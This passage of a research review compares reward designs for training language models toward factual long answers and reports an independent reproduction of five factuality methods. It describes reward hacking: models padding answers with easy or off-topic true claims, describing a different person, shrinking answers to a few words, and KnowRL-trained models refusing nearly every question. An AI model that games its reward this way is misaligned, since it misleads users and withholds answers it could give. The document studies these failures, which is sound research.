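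| Model and training | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, supervised | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.8 / 6.3 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia check | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
| FactTune, model confidence | 10.6 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, supervised | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia check | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| FactTune, model confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

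With the Wikipedia check, the total number of claims fell in three of four cases, but the number of correct claims rose in all four. With the confidence version, the number of correct claims fell on biographies. One possible reason answers didn't shrink further is that DPO used a fixed set of short paragraphs that the model already tended to write. If none of those paragraphs consisted of a single safe claim, the training data had no example of such an answer to reinforce.

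In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared training Llama-2-70B for precision with training it for helpfulness. In a pilot with a 7B model, they had found that training on biographies written with the help of retrieved documents made the model less factual, even though those biographies were more accurate than its own. They therefore built their DPO pairs from the model's own answers. One set of pairs ranked answers by precision, and the other by how well they followed the instruction, as judged by the model itself.

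The table compares the models produced by each kind of training with the supervised model they started from. Alpaca Fact is a set of factual requests from users. The win rate is the share of general instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of the model trained only to follow instructions.

| DPO pairs | Biography length | Biography claims, correct / wrong | Alpaca Fact length | Alpaca Fact claims, correct / wrong | Win rate |
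|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.1 / 26.8 | – | 16.7 / 29.0 | 27.1% |
| Instruction-following | +22% | 24.6 / 35.0 | +64% | 22.9 / 34.6 | 50.0% |
| Precision | −5% | 19.8 / 23.9 | +23% | 17.5 / 19.0 | 40.8% |
| Both | +14% | 23.7 / 30.3 | +58% | 23.1 / 28.7 | 51.7% |

Precision training shortened only the biographies, and only slightly. Training on the instruction-following pairs lengthened them by more, adding an average of 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones per biography. Using both kinds of pairs gave results in between. Biography precision barely changed, rising from 44.7% to 44.9%, but the model became much more helpful. The complete FLAME method also changed the supervised training, and reached 47.9% precision with a win rate of 51.2%.

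Some shortening is desirable. After FLAME training, the model wrote relatively little about the obscure actress Marianne McAndrew but gave a detailed and mostly correct biography of the well-known actor Ji Sung. But precision can't show whether an answer is short because the model knows little or because it left out things it knows. FActScore, the measure used in both studies, originally included a penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims. Lin and colleagues left out the penalty because they expected the helpfulness test to cover detail.

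### Checking claims during training

FactTune and FLAME scored their answers before DPO began. GRPO needs a score for every new rollout, so a slow fact checker holds up the whole training run. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025, solved this by speeding up VeriScore, a fact checker with three steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims that evidence could confirm or refute.
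2. A program searches Google for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the search results support the claim.

The original program does most of this in sequence and takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues processed all sentences at once, ran the searches in parallel, and checked all the claims together. With copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct running on 32 GPUs, the average time fell below five seconds. For the final tests, they used the original VeriScore with different language models, so the gains are less likely to depend on quirks of the training checker.

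The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. They generated ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned the model on the most precise answer to each. This raised average precision over six test sets from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then trained the model on another 4,000 questions using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

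### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

The reward for a response in the correct format is

S / (T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + S) + μ · W

where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The original model also serves as the judge. The constants λ and μ set the weights for detail and relevance, and a malformed response gets −1.

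Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. This also reverses the order of the two answers. The answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 now gets 8/11, or 0.73, and the answer with one safe claim gets 1/2. At equal precision, the answer with more claims always scores higher. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), who independently repeated the training, also point this out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

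The added 1 removes only the most extreme incentive for brevity. An answer with three safe claims gets 3/4, which still beats 8/11 for an answer with eight supported claims. The detail term can reverse this ranking too, if its weight λ is large enough. Going from three supported claims to eight adds 0.81 to ln(1 + S). With λ = 0.1 this adds 0.081 to the reward, more than the short answer's 0.023 lead, but with λ = 0.01 it adds only 0.008.

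Chen and colleagues trained models with different combinations of the three terms. The table shows averages over the six test sets. GPT-4o determined the win rate by comparing each answer with the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
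| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward alone did not make answers less detailed here, although Chen and colleagues warn that optimising only for factuality can make them much shorter. The added 1 may have helped prevent this, but the policy also seems to have raised its precision by adding easy facts. Its win rate fell to 43.5%, and Chen and colleagues found that some of the facts had little to do with the question.

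Adding the detail term made this worse. Precision and detail both improved, while the win rate dropped to 36.9% because the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes by saying he was an immigration attorney and then giving many correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% while lowering precision by only 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer. Chen and colleagues chose this version, which gives no weight to detail (λ = 0), as their main model. They report that its precision is 23.1 points higher than the original model's and that it makes 23% more supported claims, so detail increased without being directly rewarded. Adding a small weight on detail to this version produced about four more supported claims and two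 more unsupported ones. A larger weight pushed the win rate below 50% again.

A version trained with DPO instead of GRPO had a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the main model, but a win rate of only 37.8%. This comparison isn't a fair test of the two algorithms, because Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision without using the relevance judgement. They required the two answers in a pair to differ in length by no more than about 10%. Without that rule, the more precise answer would usually have been the shorter one, and DPO could have learned simply to write less.

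The main model's helpfulness also varied between test sets. On the hardest one, Factory-Hard, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, but the win rate was 47.1%. Precision improved partly because the answers became less specific. Asked about Bellevue Hospital, the original model invented a founder and a figure of more than 170,000 emergency visits a year. The trained model omitted both and called the emergency department one of the busiest in New York City. This is better than a made-up number, but S counts vague and precise claims equally, so the reward doesn't encourage a model to state the true figure even when it can.

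### Judges that prefer longer answers

The relevance term works only as well as its judge, and many judges are biased by answer length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual problem, in which people tend to rate longer answers higher, reward models learn this pattern, and the policy's answers grow longer during training.

Not all judges prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models on pairs in which one answer was padded. Three of them, including a Llama model, preferred the padded answer, while Claude preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it. Fein and colleagues found that the old DeBERTa reward model favoured long answers but several newer reward models penalised them. Developers had trained these newer models on data meant to remove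 the preference for length, and some scored short wrong answers above longer correct ones.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on two other rewards in their experiments with Binary RAR. With an LLM judge's rating of overall quality as the reward, the share of unsupported claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. With VeriScore's precision as the reward, that share fell to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. The judge's ratings depended little on accuracy. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one example answer, its rating rose by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

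Mixing the two rewards can therefore produce more detail but also more errors, as it did in FLAME's biographies. The best weights also depend on the judge, because a judge that already prefers short answers would strengthen the precision reward's push toward brevity instead of countering it.

### Checking coverage against a list

Another approach is to specify which facts a good answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Baidu, September 2025), Li, Wang and colleagues prepare a list of these facts for each training question. Before training, they sample eight answers from the model, extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia, and keep the important ones that Wikipedia supports. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the lists averaged 11 items. Since every item comes from the model's own answers, the list includes only facts the model can already produce.

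During training, a small model compares each response with the list and marks every item as correctly stated, contradicted or missing. The reward has three factual parts:

- **Coverage** is the share of all items that the response states correctly.
- **Accuracy on the list** is the share of correct statements among the items that the response addresses.
- **Truthfulness** is the average probability of being true over all claims in the response, as estimated by another model trained on claims checked against Wikipedia.

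The main version gives truthfulness a weight of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Li and colleagues add smaller rewards for format and general quality, and a length penalty. The penalty is zero up to 850 tokens and then grows steadily to −1 at 2,048 tokens, so an answer of about 1,450 tokens loses 0.5. This discourages long answers, while the coverage reward discourages answers that are too short.

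None of this requires a web search during training. After about 20 hours of preparation, scoring the responses took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B when Li and colleagues changed the weights. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32 for LongWiki or 64 for LongFact, capped at 1. The win rate is against the model before training.

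| Factual reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.66 | 43.5% | 0.61 | 68.5% | – |
| List only | 0.68 | 42.4% | 0.73 | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| List and truthfulness | 0.68 | 55.2% | 0.78 | 70.4% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.37 | 72.4% | 0.63 | 79.3% | 36.8% |

The truthfulness score is an average over claims, so it creates the same incentive as precision. Used alone, it gave the highest precision but cut LongWiki recall almost in half. The list alone increased recall but slightly lowered precision. Using both improved recall and precision on both test sets.

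The win rate of 94.6% probably exaggerates the benefit. Responses grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during training, and Li and colleagues told the judge, GPT-4.1, to consider comprehensiveness as well as factuality. On the harder Factory questions the win rate was 65.5%.

Adding a simple reward for the number of claims gave much of the same benefit as Li and colleagues' own method. They first ran GRPO on a DeepSeek reasoning model with FActScore as the only reward. LongWiki precision rose from 53.2% to 64.7%, but recall fell from 0.50 to 0.47, and the LongFact win rate was only 29.6%. When they also rewarded the number of claims, recall rose to 0.62 and the win rate to 70.3%, but precision was only 56.8%. Their own method did better than this combined reward on all three measures, with a recall of 0.66, a precision of 59.7% and a win rate of 79.3%.

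### When coverage makes answers too long

Rewarding coverage without precision creates the opposite problem, because a model can increase its reward by writing more. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of weighted requirements for a good answer. The usual reward is the weighted share of requirements that the answer meets. Extra sentences might meet another requirement, and errors don't lower the reward unless the rubric mentions them. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained this way on medical questions, its answers beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time.

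Their alternative, FORK, combines coverage R with a stricter kind of precision P, the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary:

(1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

With β = 1, an answer with a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.45, while one with 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.69. To decide which sentences are necessary, an LLM judge matches them to the requirements. Each requirement has one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that match it, and a sentence counts as necessary only if it gets enough credit. Three sentences that make the same point get a third of the credit each, so repeating a point doesn't improve the score.

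FORK kept coverage about the same but made answers 2.6 times shorter than the usual reward did. The win rate on medical questions rose to 68.0%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, it was 74.1%, compared with 22.1% for coverage alone. But FORK uses the rubric to determine what is necessary, so it can count a correct and useful sentence as unnecessary if the rubric's writers didn't think of it.

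## Five factuality methods retrained on one model

FLAME and a paper by Chen and colleagues both reported more accurate long answers, but they used different models, questions and fact checkers, so their figures don't show which method works better. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce these two methods and three others. They rebuilt each method in its original setup, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five and ran the same four tests on the results. They fully reproduced none of the published results, and no method clearly beat the model before this training on the shared tests.

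### The five rewards

As before, S is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims.

- FLAME uses DPO on pairs of answers ranked by precision, S / T.
- Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, label an answer as good if a score that combines precision and detail is above 0.75. They also label a sentence as good if evidence supports every claim in it.
- Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, use GRPO and give +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They add or subtract 1 for format, and add the share of supported facts in the model's reasoning.
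- FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method of Chen and colleagues. Its reward is S / (T + 1), plus 0.1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's.
- Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use PPO and give 1 for a right answer, plus a bonus of −2, −1, +1 or +2 that depends on how well the model seems to know the answer.

FactAlign's score is

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), where P = S / T and R = min(1, S / K)

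with K = 100. This strongly favours long answers. An answer with 60 supported claims and no errors scores exactly 0.75, so it just misses the label "good". An answer with 100 supported claims and 66 unsupported ones scores 0.752 and gets the label. The sentence labels push the other way, since one unsupported claim makes a sentence bad. In Huang and Chen's own experiments, Gemma-2B's claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

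FAITH's bonus has a different weakness. To set it, Dong and colleagues sample six answers to each question and check whether any is right and whether they all mean the same thing. This puts the question in one of four "knowledge states", which they also describe in the prompt. In their formula, the bonus depends only on the state, so every answer to a question gets the same one. PPO's baseline also depends on the question, so most of the bonus should cancel out. A refusal then earns no more than a wrong answer, although the method is partly meant to make the model refuse questions it can't answer.

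### The shared tests

Amatya and colleagues gave each method its own supervised stage and then its own DPO, KTO or reinforcement learning stage. (KTO, which FactAlign uses, is similar to DPO but learns from single answers labelled good or bad.) To save computing power, they used low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable parameters and leave the original network unchanged.

The short-answer tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The long-answer tests were 495 requests for biographies and 253 Alpaca Fact requests, scored with VeriScore. The F1 scores used K = 20 for biographies and K = 19 for Alpaca Fact. A language model also marked each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request, and the scores were recalculated without credit for irrelevant claims.

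The table shows the results for long answers.

| Model | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1, relevant claims | Claims per Alpaca Fact answer | Alpaca Fact precision | Alpaca Fact F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 29.4 | 61.8% | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 26.6 | 62.1% | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 28.1 | 59.8% | 0.478 |
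| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 33.1 | 58.2% | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 25.4 | 62.4% | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 0.1 | 10.1% | 0.012 |

Only two improvements were statistically significant, both on biographies after removing irrelevant claims. FAITH had higher precision, but only because it wrote almost nothing. FactGRPO's F1 was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's.

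The next table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the short questions.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 / 15 / 81 | 42 / 48 / 11 |
| FLAME | 3 / 12 / 85 | 42 / 47 / 11 |
| FactAlign | 3 / 16 / 81 | 44 / 45 / 11 |
| KnowRL | 3 / 15 / 82 | 40 / 47 / 12 |
| FactGRPO | 5 / 53 / 41 | 23 / 40 / 37 |
| FAITH | 5 / 95 / 0 | 17 / 80 / 3 |

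FactGRPO and FAITH changed the model the most, largely for the worse. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO attempted about three times as many questions as the untrained model (59% compared with 19%), but its share of right answers was less than 2 points higher. Its reward gives a plain "I don't know" a factuality score of 0 because it contains no supported claims, so a guess can only raise that part of the reward.

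However, FactGRPO's SimpleQA results after the supervised stage, before any training on the reward, were almost the same as its final results. Across the four methods with a separate supervised stage, the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision and F1 on long answers by less than 3 points. Amatya and colleagues suggest that the supervised examples had already fixed the format and length of the answers. The shared tests are therefore better evidence about the complete training recipes than about the rewards alone.

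Amatya and colleagues also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward, measured per thousand words, was slightly higher for the untrained model's answers than for FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward was highest for FactGRPO's own answers, but only because all the others failed the reward's format check.

### FAITH's three-word biographies

The average biography fell from 274 words before training to 3 after FAITH's supervised stage, and stayed at 3 after PPO. This happened because the supervised stage trains the model on short reference answers to trivia and science questions. A model that has learned to answer "Who starred in this film?" with a name will probably also answer a request for a biography with a few words.

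The PPO reward did nothing to make answers longer again. It counts an answer as right if either the answer or the reference answer contains the other, so a fragment can earn full credit and extra detail earns no more.

FAITH's biographies averaged only 0.4 supported claims each, so its recall was about 0.02 and its F1 was near zero, even though its precision was the highest in the table. On Alpaca Fact, its precision was only 10.1% because most of its answers contained no checkable claims, and Amatya and colleagues gave such answers a precision of 0. Without them, FAITH's precision would have been 78.1%, the highest of all.

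It is debatable whether FAITH belonged in the long-answer tests. Amatya and colleagues included it because its developers, Dong and colleagues, present it as a general method for improving factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions, and they tested FAITH only on such questions. The very short biographies show that the method doesn't transfer to long answers. FAITH's low score on TruthfulQA is stronger evidence against the method, although those questions also differ from its training data.

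FAITH also failed to produce refusals in its original setup. Amatya and colleagues' version classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown to the model, but refused almost none of them. This would be expected from the published formula. The supervised stage also included no examples of refusal, because its target was always the reference answer.

### True claims about something else

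FactGRPO's reward was higher for biographies with more irrelevant but true claims, which Amatya and colleagues call filler. When they asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. This response scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward. For Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67.

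An attempt at the requested biography would usually score lower. An average biography from the untrained model, with 12 supported claims out of about 28, would score 12/29, or 0.41, and the full relevance bonus of 0.1 would raise that to only 0.51. The bonus is too small to make up the difference, so a policy with little information about a person can score higher by changing the subject.

(These examples come from a first run, in which Amatya and colleagues had left out the relevance term. They added it in a second run, which is the one in the tables. The results barely changed, and reward still rose with filler.)

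This is good evidence that the reward can be hacked, but weak evidence that the FactGRPO model had learned to hack it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers (36% to 46%). The relevance check removed an average of 1.1 supported claims per biography for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca Fact, it removed slightly more from FactGRPO's answers (4.4 compared with 4.0). Reward and filler could also rise together simply because an answer with more supported claims has more relevant and irrelevant ones.

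Win rate fell when Chen and colleagues trained without the relevance term, which is stronger evidence that this kind of reward can make answers less relevant.

### KnowRL on long answers and refusals

KnowRL increased the number of claims per biography from 27.6 to 29.8 and lowered precision by 7 points. Its reward contains almost nothing that could prevent this, because Ren and colleagues designed it for short questions with a reference answer, and most of its parts stop working on open-ended requests. Amatya and colleagues found that the model never wrote the tags that the format term checks for. The factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, and open-ended requests don't supply a title. The only part of the reward that still varied between answers was the judge's verdict of right, wrong or refused.

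The reward probably didn't cause the longer answers, because precision had already fallen to 27.0% after the supervised stage. The supervised examples taught the model to reason before answering short questions but didn't train it to write accurate biographies.

In KnowRL's original setup, the reward for refusing was a bigger problem. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the answer part of the reward has an expected value of

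2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

compared with 1 for a refusal. Answering therefore pays only when p is above 2/3. Models of this size answer only a few percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, so on questions like these the best policy is nearly always to refuse.

Amatya and colleagues ran five versions with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows the share of refusals in the first, middle and last fifths of training. The learning rate in the released settings is ten times the one in the paper.

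| Version | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No supervised stage, paper's settings | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Same, with a software error repaired | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| No supervised stage, released settings | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Supervised stage, released settings | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

All the versions used the same basic reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether the policy collapses. The supervised stage seems to have helped by reducing refusals, from 22.7% to 3.7% in one check on 300 questions, which would leave GRPO fewer to reinforce. With the higher learning rate, the policy still ended up refusing everything. The software error had removed a tag, which more than halved the number of facts the checker found in the reasoning, but fixing it didn't prevent the collapse.

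The model that KnowRL's developers released also refuses far more often than the original. It refused 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2%. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, in line with the published improvement, but the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

The same pattern appears in a milder form in Ren and colleagues' own results. On 300 SimpleQA questions, one 7B model's refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7% and its errors fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. These percentages imply five right answers both before and after training, so the model hadn't become better at answering, though fewer errors are still useful to a user. When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for a refusal from +1 to −1, the error rate was 78.7%, so the improvement depended on rewarding refusals.

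### FLAME and FactAlign in their original setups

FLAME improved factuality less than originally reported when Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-2-70B. Biography precision was 54.2% with FLAME and 51.6% with standard training, a gain of 2.6 points compared with the published 5.6. Their results also didn't support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. GPT-4 preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's reward models, which its developers hadn't released, and the original GPT-4 judge, which was no longer available. They can't tell how much of the difference comes from these replacements.

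FactAlign's released model did better than the retrained one. The released version of Llama-3-8B made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than its starting model, and its F1@100 rose by 2.7 points. The version Amatya and colleagues retrained from Gemma-2B lost 2.6 points. They had left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen mixed into the training. Huang and Chen had found that without these data, the gain disappeared and the model repeated itself, so the gain seems to depend on the general preference data as well as on the factuality labels.

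### How the scoring choices change the results

Some scoring choices changed the results more than most of the training did. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The switch also changed the models' ranking, moving FLAME and FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to above it.

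F1 depends heavily on K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall. VeriScore usually sets K to the median number of claims in the answers being compared, so adding a new model can change the scores of all the others. In an earlier round of scoring, the untrained model's F1 for the same biographies was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 was significant with K = 20 but not with K = 23, the median after its second run was added.

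Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactGRPO and FAITH showed large losses under both judges.

VeriScore also adds noise when it splits answers into claims. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. In one biography, VeriScore counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported claims. In another, it counted bare song titles as claims.

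To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore's labels matched theirs 84% of the time. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so real precision is probably higher than reported. The relevance check also rejected too much. The researchers confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones, so it overstates the amount of filler. Both kinds of error are large compared with a gain of 0.017.

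Other researchers have proposed scores that would reward filler less. *Beyond Precision* (2026) collects facts from documents retrieved for each question and measures how many of the important, relevant ones an answer covers. Under this score, a biography of Diego Suarez would gain no recall from facts about garden designers in general. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a flat list of facts cannot capture whether an answer orders them correctly and groups them sensibly. Both proposals are for evaluation, and a policy trained on either score might find new ways to exploit it.

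### Small training runs and missing parts

The lack of clear gains doesn't prove that the five methods can't work. Amatya and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained it once with each method, so they can't measure how much the results vary between runs. They also trained adapters, which may learn less than the full-network training that Chen and colleagues used.

FactGRPO had the least fair test. Its training lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published run, both in its original setup and on the shared tests, and the average reward hardly rose. In the original setup, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca Fact, compared with published gains of about 21 and 19.5. Amatya and colleagues predicted a much smaller gain before they evaluated the model, and they describe the result as a limit on what a tenth of the training can achieve.

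FLAME's supervised stage is supposed to train the model on its own answers to factual requests, so that it doesn't learn to state facts it doesn't know. In the shared version, Amatya and colleagues instead reused answers from the much larger Llama-2-70B, which may have weakened the method.

Amatya and colleagues left out FAITH's last stage, in which a second model corrects answers using Wikipedia passages. This probably matters little, because Dong and colleagues reported only small average gains from that stage. The published gain from PPO was also small, averaging 1.2 points of precision over four datasets. Amatya and colleagues measured a gain of 0.33 points after a much shorter run.

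Amatya and colleagues contacted the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied when the team wrote its paper. They supplied the missing data for the last stage and confirmed that they had lost that stage's settings for Llama-3.
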